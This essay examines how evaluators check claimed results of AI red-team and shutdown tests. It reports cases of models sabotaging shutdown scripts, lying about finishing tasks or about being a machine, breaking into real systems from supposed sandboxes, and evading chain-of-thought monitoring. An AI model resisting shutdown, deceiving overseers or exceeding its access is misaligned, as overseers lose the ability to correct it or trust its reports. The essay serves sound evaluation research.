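# How evaluators confirm claimed outcomes of AI red-team and shutdown tests

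## What a test result claims and what would make it true

A red-team exercise is a test in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail or misbehave. A shutdown test checks only whether a model allows a shutdown when its environment or an instruction calls for one. AI developers run these tests on their own models. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that also test the models or check the developers' claims about them. The operator is whoever runs a test and reports its result. Most readers see only the operator's report.

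Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The models in the test had to solve simple maths problems one at a time, after a notice that the machine might shut down before they finished. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, o3 replaced the script in those seven runs and kept requesting problems. Two other OpenAI models did the same, codex-mini in 12 runs and o4-mini in one.

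### Five claims in one result

Even if the report is entirely honest, it isn't obvious how much to believe, because people use the o3 result to support at least five claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

1. The event happened. In seven runs the script changed and the model kept working. This concerns the end state, the condition of the test environment after a run. A file-system record showing the original script intact would refute it.
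2. The model caused the event. The rival suspects are a person and the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory and carries out its actions. If the script also changes when the operator runs the harness with no model attached, the claim is false.
3. The event happens at a stated rate, here about 7 percent. A much larger batch of runs under the same settings, with a clearly different share of sabotage, would refute it.
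4. The event happens for a stated reason. Some readers saw self-preservation. Palisade itself offered a hypothesis about training, namely that developers may accidentally reward models for getting around obstacles. Either explanation fails if the operator takes the supposed cause away and the behaviour stays the same.
5. The event would happen outside the test. Records of many real shutdowns, in comparable work, with no interference from the model would count heavily against this.

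The measured rates are imprecise. If the runs are independent, 7 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 14 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), and codex-mini's 12 in 100 with about 6 to 20 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the counts don't establish which model sabotages more. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the general form of such a claim: under a setting S and an evaluator E, behaviour B occurs at rate p. Unless both S and E are specified, it is unclear what p measures.

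Claims about motive need a different sort of evidence. Gupta and colleagues distinguish behavioural evidence (what the model does), functional evidence (what the behaviour causes downstream) and causal evidence (why it happens). They consider claims about intent unsupported until someone has intervened on the proposed cause and tested the alternatives. On their reading, shutdown results do not yet show whether the cause is self-preservation, ambiguous instructions or an incentive to finish the task. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of two other studies often cited for self-preservation, where role-play or plain instruction-following could still explain the results.

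Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and found that none had high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting the finding to carry over to other settings. They add that such grounds may be unobtainable for the most dangerous behaviours, since a responsible researcher will not stage a fully realistic loss of control. That seems right, and the gap is evidence of neither danger nor safety. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to make sure that results provide much information about behaviour outside the specific settings of the test.

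Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, while adding reasoning about being evaluated decreased it. A test that finds no covert behaviour may therefore show only how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

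### The parts of a test run

Between the model and the published number stand several pieces of machinery, and each can produce a false result by itself.

The operator first has to know which model version they are testing. Names such as "latest" can point to a new model without any visible change, so *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can match a model to its published safety evaluation, does not accept them as version identifiers. Resellers may also serve a different model from the one they claim to. *KBF* (2026) audited 28 reseller access points and found 7 statistically inconsistent with the claimed models. An operator who bought access through one of those could attribute their findings to the wrong model.

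The prompt often combines instructions from more than one author, and these can conflict. In the runs behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the instructions from the benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) conflicted with those from the harness on how to decline a question. Models sometimes submitted their explanation for declining as an answer and lost marks for it. A shutdown test whose prompt includes both "finish every problem" and "allow the shutdown" runs the same risk.

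A success can also come from the harness. The same researchers found that one ready-made agent for a customer-service benchmark had actual benchmark examples in its sample prompts. They noticed this only when they analysed the logs after finishing the evaluation. From here on, "log" means a record that a machine other than the model writes, such as a server, network or file-system record.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate a test run from outside systems, but the isolation sometimes fails. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The prompt had told Claude that everything was a simulation with no internet access. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with its evaluation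 partner had left the connection open, and that Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anyone who scored those runs as simulated attacks was wrong, because the break-ins were real. However, the runs are poor evidence of what the model does when it believes its target is real.

Broken tools usually make a test understate what the model tried to do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect cases in which tool errors account for more than half of all failed tasks. If the file-editing tool fails during a shutdown test, a model that tries to rewrite the shutdown script leaves it intact, and an evaluator who checks only the file would count the model as obedient.

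The transcript is the step-by-step record of one run: prompts, the model's messages, its tool calls and their outputs. It often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Transcripts usually mislead by omission. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody can identify reward hacking (getting credit from a grader through a shortcut that does not show the behaviour being measured) without the full instructions and constraints. For example, a permitted edit looks like sabotage if the transcript omits the line that allowed it.

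Even a correctly recorded end state can mislead evaluators about what an agent did. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines an airline-booking test that includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse and alter nothing. An agent that returns empty responses also alters nothing, so it passes 38 percent of the tasks and outscores an agent built on GPT-4o. Shutdown tests can produce the opposite error. If the operator fails to reset the environment, a script altered in one run will look like fresh sabotage in the next.

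The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a run counts as a success. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of model responses with different judge models and different rules for borderline scores. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

Finally, the report can be flawed even when every test run was sound. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR thought the survey's sample size, framing and question design meant it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

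These faults can also compound. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a pipeline that loses 30 percent of the valid signal when it generates tasks, 20 percent in simulation and 25 percent at judgment, which leaves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 percent. The percentages are invented, and Caban offers the multiplication as a heuristic, not a theorem. Still, it explains why a test whose parts all look tolerable can give a poor result.

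### Reanalysis, replication and independent confirmation

A second party could check the o3 claim by asking Palisade for the original transcripts and reading them. This reanalysis can expose a bad grader or an overstated report, but it helps little with data missing from the record.

Replication means running the same test again, by the same or another team, to see whether the result returns. It is a good way to catch results that were due to luck, but it is bad at catching faults in the test's design. The empty-response agent would pass the impossible airline tasks on every run, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes more generally that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically under-covering what it is meant to measure. A failed replication is also ambiguous because, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes, the second team cannot be sure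 whether its methods differed or the underlying model had changed.

Independent confirmation requires support from a party and a record that the claimant does not control, so repeating the claim is not enough. OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental body's incident monitor, restates Palisade's finding under a respected organization's name but adds no new observation of the model.

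The harder case is a careful outside reviewer that is unpaid by the developer and free to publish criticism, but gets all its evidence from the developer. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are partly like this. In its review of the 2025 pilot report, METR judged the evidence reasonably complete, with few areas where a little more information might have changed its opinion. That judgment is useful, but a reviewer can only assess completeness against what it knows or thinks to ask about, and a developer can leave something out without meaning to.

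Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for break-ins, using an automated search because of the volume, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August 2026 while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. An outside reviewer who had received only the first selection could have read every transcript honestly and still confirmed the wrong total.

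The remedy is a record from a different source, such as the server logs of an organisation that a model attacked. An attestation is a signed statement, by hardware or a person, that a stated process took place. It can also help tie a record to a particular run, but it doesn't show whether the test was any good.

### One verified instance, or many runs

The amount of evidence a claim needs depends on its logical form. "This model can be made to fail" is an existence claim, so a single run establishes it, provided someone has verified that the failure happened and that the model caused it. Evaluators don't need to know how often the model fails, what its motive was, or how it behaves outside the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its red team found one attack pattern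 that drew forbidden cyber content from the model on all the malicious queries OpenAI had provided. That finding would still be true if many other testers had tried to break the safeguards and failed.

Kirgis and colleagues make a similar distinction for people who read transcripts. To find out whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases may be enough, and the main concern is that the search missed some. Claims about what causes a behaviour need an experiment or something close to one.

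An existence claim leaves out how much the failure matters. Even an attack that works in only 1 percent of independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. OpenAI therefore suggests that reports consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate.

The claim "This model does not resist shutdown" is much harder to support, because it also covers runs that nobody has tested. Zero sabotage in 100 independent runs still allows a true rate of up to about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes roughly 3,000 runs without sabotage, and a 0.1 percent rate would still mean about a thousand failures in a million real shutdowns.

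Repeating a prompt doesn't show how a model will respond to different wording. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro never sabotaged the shutdown script in the 100 runs of Palisade's main test. When Palisade removed the line asking models to allow the shutdown, Gemini sabotaged it in 9 runs of 100, according to a Palisade post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*. A safety claim therefore has to specify the model versions, prompts, tasks, tools and amount of computing effort it covers. In one set of UK cyber tests that OpenAI cites, raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

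There is no settled list of conditions for shutdown tests. OpenAI's playbook covers capabilities, safeguards and comparisons between models, but a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment or about what a model tends to do, which is what a shutdown test measures. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a score of zero across many trials as a sign of a broken task or grader before drawing conclusions about the model. A shutdown test that finds zero sabotage should be treated with the same suspicion, and an operator can check it by running a model explicitly instructed to resist and seeing whether the grader detects the resistance.

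## Reports that rest on someone's word

Sometimes the only public evidence for a result is the word of someone such as the operator, a participant or a user with a screenshot, and nobody else can examine the run. Such testimony can establish that something happened at least once, if the witnesses are independent of each other and would lose something by lying. It is weak evidence of how often it happens or why.

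### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe if it could only exchange text with a human guard, because the guard could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky proposed a game to test this. He would play the AI, his opponent would play the "gatekeeper", and they would talk in a private chat for at least two hours. If he failed to talk his way out, he would pay the gatekeeper. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out and confirmed it publicly, but the players kept the conversations secret.

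The secrecy was a rule of the game. Yudkowsky's reason was that sceptics who read the winning argument would tell themselves it wouldn't have worked on them. That may well be true, but the secrecy means that only the two players could check what happened in each game.

The outcomes are still fairly credible. Under the rules that Yudkowsky wrote up after the second game, the gatekeeper announces any release, with a digital signature if possible. The gatekeeper has little reason to invent a release, since it means losing both the money and the argument. The players could have colluded, but Russell and McFadzean would then have had to embarrass themselves to support someone else's thesis.

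The games show only that two people who expected to refuse ended up agreeing. No AI took part. The rules forbid real-world inducements, and Yudkowsky says he followed that rule in both games, but an outsider can't tell whether he won with an argument that a real AI could use or, for example, by pointing out that a release would be good publicity for his cause.

Yudkowsky's two wins out of two don't give a success rate either. In a 2008 essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he reported three more games for higher stakes, of which he won one and lost two. Other people's games have the same problem. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* reports a loss, which is credible for the same reason as Russell's admission, and Tuxedage claims two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* Defeats for the AI side make duller stories. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*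 describes a game that the winning gatekeeper found too uninteresting to summarize.

Selective reporting can make wins look much more common than they are. Suppose the AI player wins 5 percent of games, and players write up half of the wins but only one loss in fifty. Then about 57 percent of the published games will be wins, even if every account is honest. Yudkowsky suggests that players announce each game in advance, which would let others ask about the games that nobody reported. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

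### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary of his talk, the drone's training rewarded it for destroying missile sites, and it killed the human operator, who could veto its strikes. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it.

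Only the Air Force could check this, and after the press picked up the story, it denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the drone scenario was a thought experiment nobody had run.

The original account came from one witness, who identified no model, date or record. The attack on the tower was a vivid detail that made the story sound like something people had observed. The story also fitted what many AI researchers already expected from a badly specified objective, so they had less reason to ask for the logs. The retraction is testimony too, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story. However, Hamilton lost some credibility by correcting himself, and his correction agreed with his employer's account, so most likely no test took place. The scenario may still usefully illustrate how an objective could go wrong,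 but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

### What the TaskRabbit story left out

GPT-4 did exchange messages with a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI published a short excerpt in the safety document it released with the model in March 2023. GPT-4 was trying to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. As *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* complains, most people know only sensational versions, in which a lying AI manipulates a worker.

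The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR, ran the test. Until it published more, the worker could have confirmed the messages but could not have known who or what wrote them. *The TaskRabbit example*, which the center published later, describes most of the run, and the division of labour looks rather different from that in the popular version.

The idea of hiring a human came from the prompt, which included instructions to get someone to open an account at 2Captcha, a paid puzzle-solving service. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a fake name ("Mary Brown") and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher clicked and typed as it instructed and described the results in text. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when the model's instructions were ambiguous.

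GPT-4 wrote the job advertisement, offered $20 and picked the worker, who created the account. Logging in then required another CAPTCHA. The model proposed delegating it to another copy of itself, which presumably couldn't have seen the image either. The researcher then deleted the model's reasoning and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, got one puzzle solved and met a second. The worker then asked, for the first time, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse, and it wrote the lie itself. The worker sent a second solution, but the puzzle expired before the model submitted it, and the researcher ended the run.

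The published record supports the claim that GPT-4, at least once, wrote a lie to conceal from a person that it was a machine, and it contains no instruction to tell that lie. The fake name weakens the claim somewhat, since the researchers had already given the model a false identity to maintain. Contrary to two other popular claims, GPT-4 did not come up with the idea of hiring a human, and the lie did not get it into the account.

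The Alignment Research Center says it helped the model over seemingly trivial obstacles because it wanted to explore capabilities just beyond those of current models. That aim was reasonable, but the help makes the run unsuitable for measuring autonomy. In its later tests, the group stopped helping agents that got stuck.

### A developer's summary of its own logs

Developers now often report incidents from logs that only they hold. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company called GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. The company claimed that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that China does not support hacking,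 according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

Critics immediately asked for indicators of compromise, which Anthropic had not published. These are traces of an attacker, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that the outlet asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

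Anthropic did reply elsewhere, in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. It did not want to make the indicators public. Some of these recipients could therefore check part of the story, but Klein did not name them, so readers don't know whom to ask. The victims could have checked the intrusions against their own records, but Anthropic did not name them either.

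The indicators would have settled only part of the dispute anyway. They could show that an attacker had entered certain networks, but probably not how much of the work Claude did, because the group relied mostly on common open-source tools, which leave similar traces whoever runs them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for prompts, code samples and failures, which were closer to what was needed. She also pointed out that no outsider knew how often humans had intervened.

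The figure of 80 to 90 percent is hard to interpret without such records, because it depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing. Measured by time, the human share would be about 1 to 14 percent. But Klein told CyberScoop that humans had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. His statement is compatible with the percentage, which covers only tactical work. It fits less well with the company's description of an attack "executed without substantial human intervention".

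Anthropic also treats the speed of the operation as proof of autonomy. Its web summary of the report originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a difference of perhaps a thousandfold. The lower speed is still too fast for a human typist, so it partly supports the argument. But speed alone shows only that a program was sending the requests, and a human-written script could do that without Claude choosing the steps. The correction also shows that honest testimony can be wrong, and outsiders could not check either number because they had no request logs.

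Anthropic seems to have had both something to lose and something to gain from its report. It admitted that spies had misused its product, and it volunteered that Claude had overstated its findings and claimed to have credentials that didn't work. But an account of Claude doing the work of a team of hackers could also serve as an advertisement, and the researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff". The usual presumption in favour of an embarrassing admission is therefore weaker here than it was for the losing gatekeepers.

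Repetition made the account look better supported than it was. Two weeks later, in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited the company's disclosures "combined with public reporting". If two independent witnesses are each wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. If the second is a news story that only repeats the first, the chance that both are wrong stays at one in ten. The committee's hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), lists an Anthropic department head, Logan Graham, among the witnesses in December 2025. False statements to Congress can be a crime, which discourages lying but does little to prevent honest mistakes like the one about the request rate.

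Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic's next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), did include indicators of compromise. For one Russia-linked campaign, Anthropic also cited an investigation by Microsoft. This is considerably better evidence that a campaign existed, but it adds nothing new about GTG-1002. The report also doesn't give a rate of misuse. Martin observes that the company left out overall figures, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

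### Screenshots from users

Users also post accounts of what an AI system did to them. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs collected such posts from X, formerly Twitter, for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour. Public accounts, such as the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), described the result as nearly 700 documented real-world cases.

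The selection had several stages.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts with an AI term, a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and an image or chat link | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a screen by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Incidents left after the researchers merged duplicates | 698 |

The 183,420 "transcripts" in the paper's abstract are posts that one model, instructed to keep borderline cases, flagged as possibly relevant. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which on the study's scale means that a scheming-related explanation looked more plausible than a mundane one, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were doubts about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or higher. The incidents also include open disobedience, such as an agent that kept deleting a user's emails after being told to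 stop. The study doesn't describe these as 698 cases of scheming, and it would be wrong to do so.

Most of the protection against fakes came from the scoring prompt, which told the model to mark down jokes, memes, scams and promotional posts and to judge whether the evidence was plausible. The researchers also looked further into the background of some incidents and had two experts score 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This is decent evidence that different readers judge the same screenshot alike, but weak evidence that the screenshot is genuine, since a skilful fake could fool all of them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some fakes may remain, and suggest contacting the people who posted. They trust public links to a conversation more than screenshots,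 because users can't doctor the linked conversation.

Some reports also rely on a confession by the AI. In one, a system admits that it invented trading results "to sound authoritative". A model can produce a fluent confession because the user accused it, so the confession is weak evidence of motive. A check confirming that the system never ran the trading tests would be better evidence that it invented the results.

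The highest-scoring incident is an example of good testimony. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote his own account, the agent's post was public, and the agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not tell it to do anything like this. Shambaugh and the owner had different interests, and the owner had a reputation to lose. It seems well established that the attack happened, but its cause is less certain because outsiders have to trust that the released instructions were complete and in use at the time.

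The study counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many, while the number of posts that passed the screen rose only 1.7 times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that this could reflect a greater tendency to scheme, wider use of agents, or changes in what people report. If use of agents tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence of a problem, the count would rise almost fivefold with no change in any model's behaviour.

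Calculating a rate would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. Posts on X can't supply that number because people seldom post screenshots of agents that obeyed. Companies also often forbid their staff to share screenshots of agents that disobeyed. The researchers conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than they found. That is plausible, although undetected fakes and ordinary malfunctions inflate their count of 698.

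The columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi objects that the study relies on its language rather than its data to make its case, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes the use of anecdotes in scheming research more broadly. The choice of threshold also matters. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The difference between that count and the study's 698 probably has more to do with how the two groups searched and what they counted than with how AI agents behave.

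### Good reasons to withhold records

Withholding records is often legitimate. Attackers can learn from published indicators what defenders have noticed. Martin reports that when security products flagged the Russia-linked group's tools, the hackers used Claude to find and change the flagged parts, then used the tools again. Imitators could also use prompts that got a model to attack real organisations. Privacy is another reason to withhold details. The Alignment Research Center concealed the TaskRabbit worker's name, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames from the posts they analysed. Companies also risk being punished for candour, and David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, warns that they will stop disclosing misuse unless they have an incentive or a duty to disclose it.

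These are reasons to keep some records from the public, but they rarely justify keeping everything from everyone. A developer can let a named outsider read the logs and publish what they confirm, or it can release an edited record. The TaskRabbit document omits account details and the exact wording of some prompts, but readers can still see who thought of hiring a human. Anthropic could likewise have explained how it arrived at the 80 to 90 percent figure without identifying any victims.

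## What transcripts and logs can and cannot show

A test run usually leaves several records, written by different parties. Who wrote each one matters because a model that misbehaves may also misdescribe what it did, and in some set-ups it can access the files that would contradict its account.

| Record | Who writes it | Can the tested model reach it? | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
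| Transcript | The harness, which combines text from the operator, the model and the tools | The model supplies much of the text, but can edit the saved file only if the harness keeps it within reach | What the instructions were, and whether the model caused the event |
| Chain of thought | The model | Yes, the model composes all of it | Why the event happened, but only weakly |
| Tool-call record | The harness or the tool's own software | The model writes each request, and the tool returns the result | Whether the model caused the event |
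| File-system snapshot | A program that the operator runs, ideally from outside the sandbox | The model can change files before the snapshot, which is often what the test measures | Whether the event happened |
| Network or server log | A router, or the machine that received the traffic | Normally not, unless the model breaks into that machine | Whether the event happened, including outside the sandbox |

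An evaluator needs the records of every run to find out how often an event happens. These records do not directly show what the model would do outside the test.

Transcripts are easy to misread because their text comes from several sources. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AISI's tests of nine models. Whenever a model replied without calling a tool, the harness inserted a message urging it to carry on, and the transcript listed that message under "user" although no person had typed it. In a shutdown test, a reader could mistake such a message for an operator telling the model to keep working.

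### Complete, intact and faithful

A record is complete if no runs or steps are missing. The simplest way to check for missing runs is to count them. In AISI's study, nine models each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times, which should give 6,390 transcripts, the number AISI analysed. Within a run, every tool call should be followed by an output or an error. Long runs need an extra check because many harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary when the model's context window fills up. If the harness saves only the text still in the context window, the original steps are lost.

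Missing runs bias results most when a run's outcome affects whether it is missing. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) filter out incomplete runs before they analyse a set of hacking tests. That is sensible there, but it could badly distort the results of a shutdown test, where a run that ends abruptly may be one in which the machine shut down as intended. If the filter removed 50 of the 93 runs without sabotage in a test like Palisade's, the measured sabotage rate would double, from 7 in 100 to 7 in 50.

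Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts, and it then widened the search to roughly 481 million. According to Anthropic, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, because a search that caught only half of all such incidents would have had about a 6 percent chance of catching all four. But the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like, so it may do worse on an incident of a different kind.

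A record is intact if nobody has altered it, either while it was being written or afterwards. Investigators found altered transcripts in 2026. To make later changes detectable, the operator can compute a hash of each file as soon as the run ends and give it to an outsider. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and even a one-letter edit produces a different one. Tamper-evident logs apply the same idea to every entry as a machine writes it.

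A matching hash doesn't rule out tampering before the operator computed the first hash. To check whether the model could have tampered with the records earlier, the operator can enter the sandbox with the model's permissions and try to find, edit and delete them. It's risky to assume that this will fail. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This doesn't show that the agent could have changed any records, but it had access to more information than its operators intended.

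The third property is faithfulness, meaning that the record describes what the software actually executed. GPT-4's TaskRabbit transcript is a doubtful case, because a researcher did the clicking and typed in descriptions of the results. An evaluator can test faithfulness by sampling tool calls from the transcript and looking for their effects in a record that neither the model nor the harness wrote. An edit should show up in the file-system snapshot, and a download in the network log. Checking in the other direction is also useful, because a file change with no matching tool call means that either something other than the model changed the file or the transcript is missing a step.

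### A model's account of its own conduct

An evaluator can also ask the model what it did, but the answer may well be false. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a summary of the group's tests of new models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, feigned completion of tasks or denied its previous actions. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (2025) describes GPT-5 submitting falsified measurements to auditors in a test scenario and breaking explicit promises never to use certain tools. An evaluator could not have detected the broken promises from the model's statements alone and would have needed to compare those statements with its tool calls.

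Evaluators can also set a task whose outcome they already know. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that was impossible to complete, so any report of success had to be false. OpenAI says in the model's system card, the safety document released with it, that GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex.

A model can give a false account of its actions without intending to deceive. At each step in AISI's harness, the model received its earlier messages but not its earlier reasoning. If someone had asked it at the fiftieth step why it had edited a file at the tenth, it would have had to infer a motive from its visible actions, much as an outsider would. Compaction can also remove the record of those actions.

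The wording of a question also affects a model's answer. Anthropic studied this using the transcript of its most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, although 15 outside machines installed the package and PyPI removed it within an hour. Researchers cut off the transcript at various points and inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to the ordinary question and in 27 percent when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

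When the model did admit some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it took back the admission and claimed that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That doesn't quite seem to follow, because the model may have had no settled belief to report, or may have changed its mind under questioning. Either way, the answers are poor evidence of what it believed when it acted.

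### Chain of thought as evidence

The chain of thought looks more promising because the model writes it before acting, usually without a question to steer it. Researchers ask whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the actual causes of the behaviour (a different sense from the faithfulness of a record), and whether it is monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to detect the behaviour of interest.

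Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who tried six kinds of hint and found that models usually didn't mention them. The summary puts the disclosure rate at well under 20 percent, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies dramatically with the model and the type of hint. Chen and colleagues also found that reward hacking often went unmentioned, even in models that had not been trained against a monitor. They concluded that reading the chain of thought can flag misbehaviour but cannot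 rule it out.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that it remains hard to predict when a model will leave out the real cause. A good result on faithfulness also doesn't guarantee a good result on monitorability. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that earlier work found models that appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two experiments, on three openly available models, in which a monitor's accuracy did not match the strength of the evidence from the models' internals. In the first, the models reasoned about security flaws in software. Measurements of their internal activity gave evidence of what they represented and what influenced their output, but a monitor that had the correct answers did no better than always guessing the most common category. In the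 second, the models received hints attributed to an authority. The monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact cause.

In a shutdown test, the chain of thought is much more useful when it contains something incriminating. If a model writes that it will disable the shutdown script so it can finish its problems, and then does so, the evaluator has a plausible motive and can test it by changing the incentive. If the model writes nothing about the script, its motive remains unknown.

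In its July 2026 account of its own incidents, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it took them for part of an exercise. That explanation relied on what Claude wrote in its chain of thought. The company has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

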